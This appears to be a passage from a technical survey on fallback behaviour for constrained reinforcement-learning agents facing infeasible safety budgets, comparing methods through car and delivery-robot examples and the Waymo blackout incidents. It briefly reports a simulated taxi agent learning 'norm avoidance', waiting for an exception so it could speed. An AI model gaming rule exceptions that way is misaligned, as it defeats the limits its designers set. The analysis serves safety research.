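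Ma and colleagues say their method finds the safest possible policy in infeasible states, but when any collision has a cost of 1, every policy here fits that description.

Discounting can break the tie, because a later collision then counts for less. If the car makes a decision every 0.1 seconds and the discount factor is 0.99, the discounted cost is 0.86 for a crash after 1.5 seconds and 0.82 for a crash after 2 seconds. The lexicographic agent now brakes, but only because braking delays the crash. If it could swerve and hit a wall at 18 m/s after 2.5 seconds, it would do that instead, because the discounted cost would be only 0.78.

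The shape of a graded cost matters too. Suppose swerving has a 60% chance of avoiding the obstacle and otherwise leads to a crash at 20 m/s:

| Cost of a collision | Expected cost of braking | Expected cost of swerving | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | Swerve |
| Impact speed | 10 | 8 | Swerve |
| Impact speed squared | 100 | 160 | Brake |

Impact energy grows with the square of the speed, so the last row may be closest to the physical damage. But a designer who most wants to avoid any contact with a pedestrian might prefer the first row.

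A graded cost also makes the budget harder to interpret. With a cost of 1 per collision, a budget of 0.1 allows a 10% chance of a crash. If the cost is the impact speed, a budget of 1 allows a 10% chance of a crash at 10 m/s or a 5% chance of one at 20 m/s. The designer of a lexicographic agent can avoid this by ranking collisions first, impact speed second and reward third. The car then brakes whenever a crash is certain, and the collision threshold still limits the probability of a crash. If the values are learned, the first objective needs a small tolerance, because estimation errors would otherwise break ties between actions that are equally likely to cause a crash before the agent compared their impact speeds.

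### Making the remaining budget part of the state

A car that crashes exceeds its budget in a single step. Other agents spend theirs gradually, so they need the kind of running total that a TLQ agent can add to its state. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add a variable z that starts at the budget d and changes after each step:

z ← (z − cost)/γ

where γ is the discount factor for costs. With γ = 1, z is simply the unspent budget. While z is at least 0, the agent receives its ordinary reward. When z is negative, it receives a fixed penalty of n at every step instead. (The paper minimizes a task cost rather than maximizing a reward, but the rule is the same.) The method changes only the environment, so it works with almost any learning algorithm.

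The aim is to keep the total cost within the budget in every run, not just on average as in an ordinary constrained MDP. Sootla and colleagues prove that if the penalty is infinite and an optimal policy has a finite total penalty, that policy solves this stricter problem. They also prove that, under mild continuity conditions, the optimal values for a finite penalty n converge to those for an infinite penalty as n grows.

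The first theorem doesn't apply if every policy sometimes exceeds the budget. Each policy then has an infinite penalty, so all policies tie and the formulation doesn't select any of them. A finite n ranks the policies, but not always sensibly. Suppose the delivery robot has three parcels and a total budget of 7. Its lowest-cost plan takes route A three times and costs 9, which is 2 over budget. If the program checks the budget after each trip, the robot does best by taking A and B first, in either order, which uses exactly 7. It then receives the penalty on the third trip whichever route it takes, so it may take C and bring its total cost to 15.

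*Sauté RL*'s formula checks the budget before each action, which creates another loophole in short tasks. The robot's third trip would still earn its normal reward because the budget had not yet been exceeded. The robot would choose C, and the episode would end before any penalty applied.

Sootla and colleagues tested the method on simulated tasks with five random seeds each. The table gives the average and 99th percentile of cost across training episodes for two of the tasks. TRPO-Lagrangian uses an ordinary multiplier.

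| Method | Robot arm reaching a target, budget 10 | Robot moving to a goal, budget 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Sauté | 4.5 / 9.1 | 0.2 / 0 |
| CPO | 10.0 / 13.2 | 17.9 / 58 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 6.4 / 14.9 | 19.2 / 55 |

Sauté earned slightly less reward than CPO on both tasks. Its 99th-percentile cost on the second task was 0, so at most about one episode in a hundred had any cost. The average cost was still 0.19, so those episodes must have averaged about 19 or more, and a few probably exceeded the budget by a wide margin.

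Sootla and colleagues fixed the obstacle positions because random placement could have produced unsolvable problems, so their experiments don't show how Sauté behaves when the budget is infeasible.

The size of the penalty n had a surprisingly small effect. In a double-pendulum balancing task, the average return was 74.9 with n = 0, 84.0 with n = 1,000 and 76.4 with n = 100,000. Even n = 0 discouraged overspending because the agent stopped earning reward when its budget ran out. Very large penalties probably caused numerical problems, since ordinary rewards lay between 0 and 1.

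Including the budget in the state also makes a mistaken budget easier to correct. Sootla and colleagues trained policies on random starting budgets between 5 and 100, then tested them at 40 and 80. These policies kept to the budget more reliably than policies trained only at 60. A designer who discovers that a budget is infeasible could therefore raise it without retraining, as long as the new budget is within the training range. An ordinary multiplier can need hundreds of updates to recover from the same mistake. The follow-up method Simmer, from *Enhancing Safe Exploration Using Safety State Augmentation*, changes the starting budget on a schedule during training. If the schedule includes infeasible budgets, the agent's behavior after overspending also affects what it learns.

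### What the penalty rewards after the budget is gone

Suppose the robot has already exceeded its budget and still has parcels to deliver. Its next route depends on how the designer wrote the penalty:

| Penalty after the budget runs out | Score of another trip | Preferred route |
|---|---|---|
| A single charge when the budget runs out | Reward | C |
| A fixed charge per trip, in addition to the reward | Reward − n | C |
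| A fixed charge per trip, in place of the reward | −n | None, as all three tie |
| A charge of λ per unit of further cost | Reward − λ × cost | C if λ is below 1, B if it is between 1 and 4, A if it is above 4 |

Only the last penalty gives the robot a reason to limit further damage. The first two make it take the most dangerous route, however large the penalty is. Under the third, its choice depends on chance differences in training, unless it can end the episode early, which it prefers because that stops further penalties. This might lead a robot to finish its task quickly, but it might also lead a car to crash sooner.

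Ending the episode when the budget runs out doesn't solve the problem either. In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan and Zhu (2024) point out that an agent that keeps the reward it has already earned has an incentive to choose unsafe actions. For example, a robot on its last parcel would lose nothing by taking route C.

Jiang, Mai and colleagues use the last kind of penalty in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*. They add the accumulated cost to the state and penalize only runs that exceed the budget. On the step that crosses the budget, the penalty is λ times the total cost so far, including that step's. After that, each unit of cost adds a penalty of λ. A variant penalizes only the excess over the budget.

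For a single delivery with a budget of 5, route B earns 6 without a penalty. Route C scores 10 − 8λ under the first version, so the robot rejects it when λ is above 0.5. Under the variant, C scores 10 − 3λ, and the robot rejects it when λ is above 1.33. If the budget is 1, every route exceeds it, and both versions rank the routes by reward minus λ times cost, as an ordinary fixed multiplier does. The robot then chooses A only if λ again exceeds 4.

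Jiang and colleagues illustrate the advantage at a feasible budget with a choice between three paths. Two have a reward of 8 and a cost of 5, and the third has a reward of 3 and a cost of 3. The budget is 4, and each path must have at least a 10% probability. Their penalty produces a safe policy at λ = 1.1, while an ordinary multiplier needs λ = 2.6 because it also penalizes the safe path. Both methods then take the two costly paths as rarely as possible and get an average reward of 4. A policy that took the costly paths half the time would use the full budget and get an average reward of 5.5.

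They prove that the policy meets the budget on average whenever

λ ≥ (R − R₀)/φ

where R is the best return without any limit and R₀ is the best return among policies that never exceed the budget in any run. The margin φ is the budget minus the largest expected cost that any policy can incur through runs that stay within the budget. For one delivery with a budget of 5, this gives (10 − 6)/1 = 4. With a budget of 4, φ is 0 and the bound is infinite, although the robot can meet that budget by taking B. With a budget of 1, no policy stays within the budget, so R₀ doesn't exist.

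In the Q-learning version of their method, λ starts at a chosen value, falls by 5% whenever no recent episode has exceeded the budget, and otherwise stays the same. Because λ never grows, its starting value determines the fallback when the budget is infeasible, just as a cap does for an ordinary multiplier.

### Limits that must hold at every moment

McMahan and Zhu study anytime constraints, which require the total cost so far to be within the budget at every step, with probability 1. In their example, a driver can't use fuel that the car has only on average, or will have only after the next filling station.

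The algorithm adds the total cost so far to the state and removes every action that has any chance of exceeding the budget. Any standard learning or planning method can then solve the remaining problem. If each action has only finitely many possible costs, the algorithm finds an optimal policy or returns "Infeasible". Any policy it returns stays within the budget, provided the algorithm's information about possible costs is correct.

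The method doesn't define what the agent does beyond that point. States in which the agent has overspent don't exist in the new problem, so if a cost turns out higher than expected, the policy has no action to take. This omission matters when the budget is fuel, because a stranded car still needs to get off the road, and refueling could bring it back within its limit. The agent can also reach a dead end without overspending. A robot with three parcels and a budget of 7 can safely take A and then B, but it then has no action left for the third parcel. The algorithm works out in advance that every plan ends like this and reports that the problem is infeasible.

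Anytime constraints also make infeasibility more common. The robot's shortcut, which costs 0 or 2 with equal probability, meets a budget of 1 on average, but half the time it breaks an anytime limit of 1. Mixing routes can't help, because every route in the mixture must satisfy the limit. With one delivery, the best return therefore drops from 6 at a budget of 4 to 2 at 3.99, and is undefined at 2.99. McMahan and Zhu prove that such jumps are a general feature of these problems.

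Finding out whether the limit is feasible is also hard. With two or more constraints, finding even one policy that satisfies them all is NP-hard. McMahan and Zhu therefore offer an approximate method that may exceed the budget by a small amount, ε. The method runs in polynomial time if the largest possible cost isn't too large relative to the budget or the size of the problem. With a budget of 2.95 and ε = 0.1, the robot could take route A, which costs 3, because the relaxed limit is 3.05.

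### Removing actions the budget cannot cover

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) applies a similar filter to limits on expected cost. For each action, the method first learns Q(s, a), the least expected cost that can follow, ignoring reward. It then allows only actions whose Q is at most the remaining budget δ, and maximizes reward among them. If outcomes are random, subtracting the costs as they arrive can leave the agent with no allowed action after bad luck. The method therefore uses a different update:

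δ′ = V(s′) + (δ − Q(s, a))/γ

where V(s′) is the least expected cost from the new state. Suppose a shortcut leads with equal probability to a clear path, where no further cost is necessary, or a blocked one, where the least further cost is 2. The budget is 1 and γ is 1. A robot that simply keeps its budget of 1 has no allowed action on the blocked path. The new rule gives it a budget of 2 there and 0 on the clear path, which still averages 1. Bad luck therefore never exhausts the budget.

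The paper proves that if the values are correct and the original budget is feasible, every policy that follows this rule always has an allowed action and meets that budget on average. If a delivery robot has a budget of 1 and every route has a Q of at least 3, the filter removes all the routes before the robot moves. The paper mentions switching to the most cautious policy when no action remains, but notes that this doesn't guarantee that the agent will meet the budget.

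In practice, the method learns from recorded data and labels each recorded action with a random budget no smaller than that action's Q, so the policy never trains on an infeasible budget. If a designer gives it one, its behavior depends on how the neural network extrapolates. To get a predictable fallback, the designer would need to add a rule, such as choosing the action with the lowest Q.

The measured costs were mostly within the limits. On a scale where 1 is the budget, the average cost was 0.57 over 21 robot tasks from Safety Gymnasium, 0.67 over eight tasks from another robot simulator and 0.81 over nine driving tasks. A competing method, CAPS, also averaged below 1 in each group, but earned slightly less reward on the robot tasks and much less on the driving tasks (0.38 against 0.69). Some violations were still large. On one button-pressing task, the average cost was 0.79 but the standard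 deviation was 2.10.

### Finding the way back to safety

Some violations are temporary. A robot that has entered a restricted area can leave it, and the designer would usually want it to do so even if leaving takes time. Ganai, Gong and colleagues, in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build this into the objective. Their method, RESPO, uses the probability φ(s) that even the safest policy will violate the constraint from state s. It maximizes the average over starting states of

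(1 − φ(s)) × return − φ(s) × expected cost

and requires zero cost wherever zero cost is possible. If φ is 0, the agent maximizes reward without any violations. If φ is 1, reward has no influence and the agent minimizes the total discounted cost.

For predictable environments, Ganai and colleagues prove that if some policy can return to the feasible set in finitely many steps, the optimal RESPO policy does too, and does so at the lowest possible discounted cost. The discount factor has to be close enough to 1. Suppose a robot in a restricted area can stay there forever at a cost of 1 per step, or leave by a route that costs 3 per step for ten steps:

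| Discount factor | Cost of staying | Cost of leaving | Lower-cost choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 24.1 | Stay |
| 0.99 | 100 | 28.7 | Leave |

The change happens at a discount factor of about 0.96. The reachability method of Yu and colleagues minimizes the worst single violation instead of the total. Their agent would stay under either discount factor, because a worst cost of 1 is lower than a worst cost of 3. Ganai and colleagues make the general criticism that an agent that minimizes the worst violation can accumulate smaller ones without limit.

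RESPO does not fix a poor cost signal. No policy can bring the braking car back to safety from 30 m, so the agent minimizes cost. If the cost is the impact speed, the agent brakes. If every collision has a cost of 1, the actions' expected costs differ only because of discounting.

The program has to learn φ, and it discounts future violations to keep the estimates stable. With a discount factor of 0.99, it estimates φ as 0.82 instead of 1 when a crash is certain but 20 steps away. Reward then has a weight of 0.18 in a state where its weight should be zero.

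A Lagrange multiplier enforces the requirement of zero cost. It can never fall, because costs can't be negative. The program scales each increase by 1 − φ, and φ is 1 where a violation is certain, so those states don't raise the multiplier. If the program learns φ too slowly, the multiplier can become very large before this scaling takes effect. Ganai and colleagues found that slowing the learning of φ led to overcautious behavior and low reward.

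The algorithm provably converges to a locally optimal policy for problems with finitely many states and actions. The proof requires the value estimates to learn fastest, followed by the policy, then φ, then the multiplier. It also assumes smooth functions and a policy that has zero cost from every feasible starting state.

In the experiments, RESPO had no violations on HalfCheetah and earned more reward than any other safe method. On a button-pressing task, Yu and colleagues' method earned slightly more reward than RESPO but had over three times as many violations. PPO-Lagrangian with a budget of 0 also kept violations low on the tasks where Ganai and colleagues tried it, but its reward was close to zero. In a test with two drones passing through a narrow tunnel, RESPO always kept the drones away from the walls and almost always kept them far enough apart. It let them move out of communication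 range, a less important limit, while one waited for the other.

### A separate policy for emergencies

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) trains two policies rather than combining reward and cost in one objective. The task policy maximizes reward and proposes each action. A safety network estimates the discounted probability of a future violation after that action. If the estimate exceeds a limit ε, a recovery policy trained only to minimize this estimate chooses the action instead.

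When the recovery policy overrides the task policy, the task policy learns as if its own proposed action had produced the result. Otherwise, it could keep proposing the same unsafe action without learning that the recovery policy always overrides it. In tests without this step, the agent rarely completed its task.

If a violation is certain, the recovery policy stays in control and minimizes cost, regardless of reward. But Thananjeyan and colleagues use only binary costs because these are easier for a designer to provide, and they end each episode at the first violation. The recovery policy therefore has no information about how severe a violation would be and can only try to make it less likely or delay it.

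The discount factor also determines how early the recovery policy takes over. In one navigation task, the discount factor was 0.8 and ε was 0.3. A violation that is certain to happen in six steps then gives an estimate of 0.8⁶ = 0.26, below the limit, while one five steps away gives 0.33. If the braking car used these values and made a decision every 0.1 seconds, the recovery policy would take over only about 10 m from the obstacle. Full braking from there would reduce the impact speed to about 17 m/s, compared with 10 m/s if the car had braked from 30 m.

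Recovery RL has no formal guarantee; Thananjeyan and colleagues leave that to future work. In their experiments, its ratio of completed tasks to violations was 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method's in simulation, and about 3 times higher on a surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles. This ratio favors agents that rarely violate constraints during training, but it doesn't measure how serious each violation was.

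In a task where a robot arm had to pull out one block without toppling others, the recovery policy was already in control when 95% to 98% of the violations happened. In those cases, the safety network had detected the danger, but the recovery policy failed to prevent the violation. Either no policy could have prevented it by then, or the recovery policy was not good enough, and the percentages don't show which. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was not in control during any violation, so the safety network had failed to detect the danger.

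Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that when recovery is hard to learn, the agent could use the same warning to call a human supervisor. This might prevent many of the remaining violations in the block task if the warning came early enough for a person to act. It would not have helped on the surgical robot, where the warning never came.

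## Which fallback designers should want

A designer can plan for five fallbacks when no policy meets the limit. The agent can call a human supervisor, commit the smallest possible violation, trade violation against reward at a fixed rate, or give up its less important limits first. The designer can also refuse to train or deploy the agent until someone revises the limit.

The delivery robot with a budget of 1 shows how much the choice of fallback matters. The table uses a penalty of u²/2 for relaxing the budget by u.

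| Fallback | What the robot does | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least possible violation | Takes route A | 3 | 2 |
| Priced trade | Takes route B | 4 | 6 |
| Lower-ranked limits first | Takes route A, because it has only one limit | 3 | 2 |
| Stopping and handing over | Waits in the depot | 0 | 0 |
| Refusing to deploy | Never starts | 0 | 0 |

The zeros leave out the cost of having someone else carry the parcel. If a courier carries it at a cost of 5, keeping the robot in the depot raises the cost from 3 to 5.

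### The least possible violation

An agent that minimizes violation needs no estimate of what is attainable, and it keeps trying even when the limit seems unreachable. *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (2023) makes a similar case for controllers that a program derives from a logical description of a task. In the classical approach, the agent "just gives up" if no strategy can guarantee the goal. The paper instead looks for a best-effort strategy, which always exists. A strategy is best-effort if no other strategy succeeds in all the same situations and at least one more.

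This gives the car a reason to brake even if every collision has the same cost. At 20 m/s and 30 m from a pedestrian, it hits the pedestrian after 1.5 seconds if it coasts and after 2 seconds if it brakes. Both actions avoid a collision if the pedestrian leaves the lane within 1.5 seconds, but only braking does if the pedestrian takes 1.8 seconds. Braking therefore dominates coasting, although both fail if the pedestrian stays in the lane.

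The weakness of least violation is that it may give up too much reward for each unit of cost it avoids. By taking A instead of B, the robot loses 4 units of reward to avoid 1 unit of cost. That is clearly right if a unit of cost is an injury and a unit of reward is a parcel, but the designer would probably prefer B if a unit of cost is a little battery wear.

But a robot that injures three people per trip even on its safest route should not be making trips. When the harm is serious enough to justify any loss of reward, refusing to act is usually better than choosing the least violation. Least violation is most useful when the agent can no longer opt out, as with the car heading for an obstacle. Even then, the cost signal must distinguish a bad crash from a mild one, unless the obstacle might move and the car might avoid a crash.

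### A price on each violation

Battery wear is suited to pricing because a designer who knows what a battery costs and what a delivery earns can work out how much wear a parcel is worth. Relaxing the budget at that price then selects B if its reward justifies its wear. It also allows the route with a wear of 3.01 and a reward of 9, which least violation rules out to save 0.01 of wear.

Hounie and colleagues point out that adding a constant to the main objective doesn't change how far their method relaxes a limit, so the designer only has to get the scale of the rewards right, not their zero point. Setting a rate for trading violations of the limit against reward doesn't work when nobody can defend the number. Such a rate is also hard to justify when one group receives the reward and another is harmed, because the people who agree to the rate are not the ones who get hurt.

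A tolerance is a cruder way to allow some violation. Alcaraz tested one on a simulated taxi that had to collect a passenger without driving on the pavement, speeding or stopping on the road. One map had a shortcut across a small strip of pavement. An agent that gave these norms strict priority didn't take it, while an agent with a tolerance of one violation did and earned more reward. Each violation counted the same, so driving on an empty pavement would count as much as driving on a crowded one.

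A tolerance also does not account for how much reward the violation brings. With a tolerance of 1, the delivery robot would take B whether B's reward were 6 or 2.1, which is barely more than A's. With a penalty of 2 per unit of cost instead, it would take B for a reward of 6 but not for 2.1.

### Smooth trade-offs instead of thresholds

Some researchers on multi-objective learning would rather do without thresholds. Their agent passes each objective through a curve that magnifies losses and flattens gains, then adds up the results. One such curve is

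f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is positive, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

where x is a safety value or a reward. Each extra unit of cost counts about 2.7 times as much as the one before, while extra reward counts for less and less.

There are good arguments for a smooth curve. The designer may not know a sensible threshold in advance, and few people care intensely about safety up to some number and not at all beyond it. A smooth curve also lets the agent learn about its task and its safety at the same time. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues found that agents with a threshold sometimes stop doing anything useful during learning because every useful action seems too risky.

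On the delivery robot, the curve gives scores of −18.0 for A, −51.7 for B and −2,978 for C, so the robot takes A. If the 3.01 route is available, it scores −17.0 and the robot takes it instead. The robot gives up 0.01 units of safety for 7 units of reward but won't give up 1 unit for 4, which is what many designers would want. This method has no budget that could be infeasible.

The result depends on the units, however. The next table leaves out the 3.01 route and records the same costs in larger units.

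| Recorded costs of A, B and C | Scores of A, B and C | Route taken |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 8 | −18.0, −51.7, −2,978 | A |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.75, 1.45, 1.17 | B |
| 0.03, 0.04, 0.08 | 1.07, 1.91, 2.31 | C |

A lexicographic agent takes A in all three cases. This is the strongest argument against the smooth approach, under which a designer who picks an unsuitable unit sets a trade-off between reward and cost without noticing. Strict priority also avoids the objection that thresholds are hard to set, because it has none. A tolerance of 0.05 would accept the 3.01 route and reject B, as the curve does in the original units, and the designer can read that tolerance directly as an amount of cost.

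Experiments on small grid worlds give mixed results. When an agent had to deliver bottles that broke if it dropped them, the smooth curve did better than a threshold during learning, though both performed equally well by the end. When it had to push a box out of the way, the threshold did better. The thresholds suited these tasks, so the experiments don't show what happens when a threshold is infeasible.

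Smooth curves look more promising for combining several kinds of harm. In the earlier example, policies P, Q and R have pairs of costs of (1, 5), (2, 2) and (5, 1). A strict ranking of the two costs leads to P or R, where the lower-ranked cost is 5. A smooth curve leads to Q, because it penalizes a cost of 5 so heavily. A designer could use the curve to combine the harms into one safety objective and still rank that objective above reward, so that no gain in reward could outweigh more harm. The designer would need to choose the units of the two harms carefully.

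### Giving up lower-ranked limits first

A road vehicle must follow many rules, and they often conflict. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) describes a pedestrian who walks into a car's lane. The car can't avoid a collision, stay in its lane and keep above the minimum speed at once. It should slow down or change lanes, because avoiding the collision matters more than the other two rules.

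*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) says that designers usually can't guarantee every rule under all conditions, so they should decide in advance which violations are justified. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) recommends that they also define degrees of violation for each rule, so that an agent that has to break a rule has a reason to break it only slightly.

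Xiao and colleagues turn this into a procedure. A program first looks for a way to control the car that satisfies every rule. If it finds none, it relaxes the least important rules and tries again, then works upward through the ranking. It adds the size of each relaxation to the quantity it minimizes, to keep the relaxations as small as possible. Any two rules must either share a rank or have a clear order. Rulebooks allow some pairs to have no order, which makes them easier to agree on but can leave an agent with no way to decide between two violations.

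The same procedure can check a drive afterwards. A drive fails if the program finds another one that would have violated the rules less. This is a more useful test than counting violations, because a car doesn't fail for a collision that no driver could have avoided. But the program can miss a better drive, as any search for a better policy can, so a pass is weaker evidence than a fail.

A careful relaxation can also avoid a problem in TLQ, where one infeasible limit blocks the limits below it. The robot with limits on cost, noise and travel time can't meet its noise limit, and relaxing the time limit alone doesn't help. But if the program next relaxes the noise limit and restores the time limit, it finds route A, which gets the robot there on time. TLQ picks route B, and the robot arrives late.

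This fallback doesn't help if the only limit is the infeasible one, as with the robot at a budget of 1. It also requires a ranking that people accept. Like any strict order, it allows a large violation of a lower rule to prevent a tiny violation of a higher one.

Exceptions can also create bad incentives. In another version of Alcaraz's taxi task, the ban on speeding lapsed when the taxi carried a passenger in the evening, and an empty taxi lost nothing by waiting. The agent learned to wait for the evening so that it could speed, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. An agent allowed to drop a limit whenever its limits conflict could similarly learn to create a conflict. To prevent this, the designer can penalize the agent for the dropped limit when it chooses the path that leads to the conflict.

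### Stopping and handing over control

Stopping is attractive because it doesn't depend on the agent's judgment about which violation is smallest. It can also remove the infeasibility. If the delivery robot can wait in its depot at no cost, it can meet a budget of 1 by taking route B for one parcel in four and leaving the rest undelivered, which gives an average cost of 1 and an average reward of 1.5. The designer then has to decide how many deliveries to give up instead of which violation to accept.

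Regulators have adopted a version of this fallback for cars. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. Autocrypt's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that some of these systems rely on a person to take over. Such a system must check that the person is ready before it hands over control. If nobody responds, it must bring the vehicle to a safe, controlled state by itself.

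The braking car, at 20 m/s and 30 m from an obstacle, cannot reach such a state. It will hit the obstacle within 2 seconds, so a person has almost no time to help. If a handover takes 5 seconds, the car travels 100 m during it and needs another 40 m to stop. The system would therefore have to raise the alarm 140 m from the obstacle to leave room for braking if the person doesn't respond.

A stationary car can still be dangerous or harmful, depending on where it stops. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out the traffic lights in about a third of San Francisco. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) reports that Waymo's driverless taxis stopped where they were or pulled over, and blocked intersections. Waymo suspended the service until the following evening.

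According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many cars asked at once that a backlog formed, and some of the delayed responses added to the congestion.

If ten operators each need 30 seconds to answer a request, a single car gets its answer in 30 seconds, but when 200 cars ask at the same moment, the last one waits ten minutes. Designers who test one car at a time would never see this delay. Infeasible limits make such bursts likely, because a storm or a power cut can make the same limit impossible to meet for every car in a city.

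Some of the robotaxis were also blocking others, so operators may have had to free certain cars first, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a research center on law and the internet. The commentary warns that this is hard if the system treats each car as independent. Nearly a year later, several Waymo cars caused traffic jams when they couldn't get through flooded streets. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that the company again paused its service there.

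A backup controller responds faster than a person and doesn't get tired, but when it takes over, it has to perform better than the agent would. Recovery RL's backup policy, for example, was already in control during most of the violations in the block-pulling task. A simple controller that engineers can check, such as one that applies full braking, may be more reliable than a learned one.

### Refusing until someone revises the limit

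A lexicographic robot takes route A whether its budget is 1 or 3.9, so its designer may never find out that the lower budget is impossible. An algorithm that returns no policy when the budget is infeasible makes the mistake visible. It also lets people decide what to give up, instead of having a multiplier's cap or step size determine it.

In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), the user states a limit and how confident the algorithm must be that its solution meets it. The algorithm returns a solution only if the data supports that confidence, and otherwise returns "No Solution Found". *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants at most a 5% probability of causing harm. The user doesn't have to choose a penalty weight, so the fallback doesn't depend on one.

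An algorithm can return "No Solution Found" either because no policy meets the limit or because it needs more data. The delivery robot's designer would have to run a feasibility test to find out which.

An algorithm that always refuses would satisfy the definition too. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* therefore suggests giving refusal a low score, so that researchers look for algorithms that refuse less often. It also says the approach suits only problems where returning nothing is acceptable. The user can sometimes go back to an existing solution, but that solution may not meet the limit either. For instance, if a hospital refuses a new dosing policy, patients still get the old one, which may be worse.

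Refusing works best before anyone depends on the agent, because a car already on the road can't wait for people to revise its collision limit. Organizations can also respond to repeated refusals by raising the limit until the program accepts it, which makes the safety check a formality. Whoever raises a limit should record the old one, the shortfall and the reason for the change.

### When agents fail to learn to be safe

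Least violation and refusal differ mainly on whether an agent should continue with its task when it can't be made safe. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* provides some evidence from three environments, with ten runs per algorithm in each. It tests three lexicographic algorithms, LDQN (a deep Q-learning version of VB-LRL), LA2C and LPPO (both versions of PB-LRL). These had no threshold and minimized cost before maximizing reward. The three competing algorithms, including RCPO, had fixed limits.

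| Environment | Task | Source of cost | RCPO's limit on average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartSafe | Balance a pole on a cart | Leaving a safe region | 10 |
| GridNav | Reach a goal quickly | Entering unsafe squares | 5 |
| Intersection | Drive through dense traffic | 1 for each collision | 1 |

In CartSafe, five of the six algorithms learned fairly safe policies. LDQN earned the most reward of these five, about as much as algorithms that ignored cost. LA2C and LPPO reduced cost more aggressively and earned less.

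In GridNav, LDQN was the safest of all the algorithms but earned no reward. The environment pushed the agent in a random direction 10% of the time, so going near an unsafe square always carried some risk. LDQN's tolerance was 5% of the best safety value, and that value is close to zero wherever the agent can stay away from unsafe squares. This left little room for risk, which may be why LDQN never reached the goal. LA2C and LPPO were less safe than LDQN but earned the most reward. A designer who needs the task done would choose one of them. If their extra risk is unacceptable, running LDQN instead achieves no more than not running an agent.

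In the Intersection task, no algorithm had fewer collisions than a random agent, but all of them learned to reach their destination more often. LA2C and RCPO earned the most reward among the algorithms that considered cost. The paper calls this result failing gracefully, because the lexicographic algorithms could still improve on their second objective.

A reasonable argument for this is that if nothing the agent does changes the number of collisions, giving up reward makes nobody safer. Under a lexicographic ordering, the agent chooses by reward in exactly this situation.

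On the contrary view, an agent that can't be made safe should not pursue its task at all. Equal collision rates don't show that the collisions were unavoidable, since all the algorithms may have failed to learn. Li and Czarnecki's best agent reduced its collision rate to 3.6% at a different simulated intersection. And even if the car can't avoid collisions in traffic, its designer can keep it out of traffic, which would prevent them but isn't among the actions that the algorithms compare.

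Success at the task may also hide safety failures. People are more likely to think a car is nearly finished if it usually reaches its destination, even if it crashes as often as a random driver. For these reasons, the contrary view seems right for deployment. During training in a simulator, where crashes hurt nobody, letting the agent learn the task first does no harm.

The experiment is weaker evidence about constrained learners. RCPO's limit allowed an average of one collision per episode. If an episode ends at the first collision, no policy can exceed that limit, so the limit did nothing to discourage collisions. A test with a limit that the agents could not meet would be more informative.

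### False alarms and missed alarms

The right fallback also depends on whether the limit is really infeasible. Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 5, at which it could earn 7, but a faulty test reports that no policy meets it. The fallbacks then have these effects:

- Least violation selects A, which is within budget but loses 5 units of reward.
- A price of u²/2 leads to a cost of 6, which breaks a budget that the robot could have met.
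- Stopping or refusing loses all 7 units of reward until someone finds the error.

Giving up a lower-ranked limit has the same problem as the price, because the agent may break a limit it could have kept. Both fallbacks can cause a real violation after a false alarm, so they should require the strongest proof of infeasibility. The least-violation fallback needs the least proof, because the lowest-cost policy meets every feasible budget. Best-effort strategies are even better in this respect, because an agent that follows one loses nothing if the goal turns out to be achievable. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) explains that if some strategy can guarantee the goal, the best-effort strategies are exactly the ones that do.

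When an alarm is missed, the limit is infeasible but nobody knows. A lexicographic robot at a budget of 1 still takes A, because its fallback doesn't depend on anyone detecting the infeasibility. The designer may wrongly believe that the robot's cost is at most 1, but this doesn't make the robot less safe. Stopping and refusing don't help here, because they start only when a test or a person raises the alarm. It therefore makes sense to have the agent minimize violation automatically and the designer refuse to deploy it if its measured cost is above the limit.

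None of this helps if the agent's model of cost is wrong. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example with a budget of 0 and two actions. The safe action has no cost and no reward, and the unsafe one has a cost of 1 and a reward of 1. The agent learns from a model whose data never included the unsafe event, so the model predicts a cost of 0 for both actions, and the agent takes the unsafe one. The agent's multiplier is based on real costs and grows without bound, but the penalty stays at 0 because the multiplier is applied to the predicted cost.

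The growing multiplier makes the budget look infeasible, although the safe action meets it. Every fallback that relies on the same model also fails. The model predicts equal costs for both actions, so a lexicographic agent picks the unsafe one for its reward, as does an agent that weighs reward against cost. Stopping when the measured cost exceeds the budget would work, as would collecting more data about the unsafe event. If predicted and measured costs disagree, the designer should fix the model before choosing a fallback.

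### Choosing a fallback

If a limit is proven infeasible before deployment, that is a good reason to refuse deployment, unless whatever would replace the agent is worse. The following table is for an agent already in operation. In any row where the agent keeps acting, if it has several ranked limits that are proven to conflict, it should give up the lower-ranked ones first. "Graded" means that the cost signal is higher for worse harm.

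| Is there a safe stopping state? | Is harm graded? | Can a person respond in time? | Infeasibility verdict | Fallback | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either | Yes | Proven | Stop, hand over, and revise the limit before restarting | Argument |
| Yes | Either | Yes | Uncertain | Stop, hand over, and keep the limit while testing whether it is feasible | Argument |
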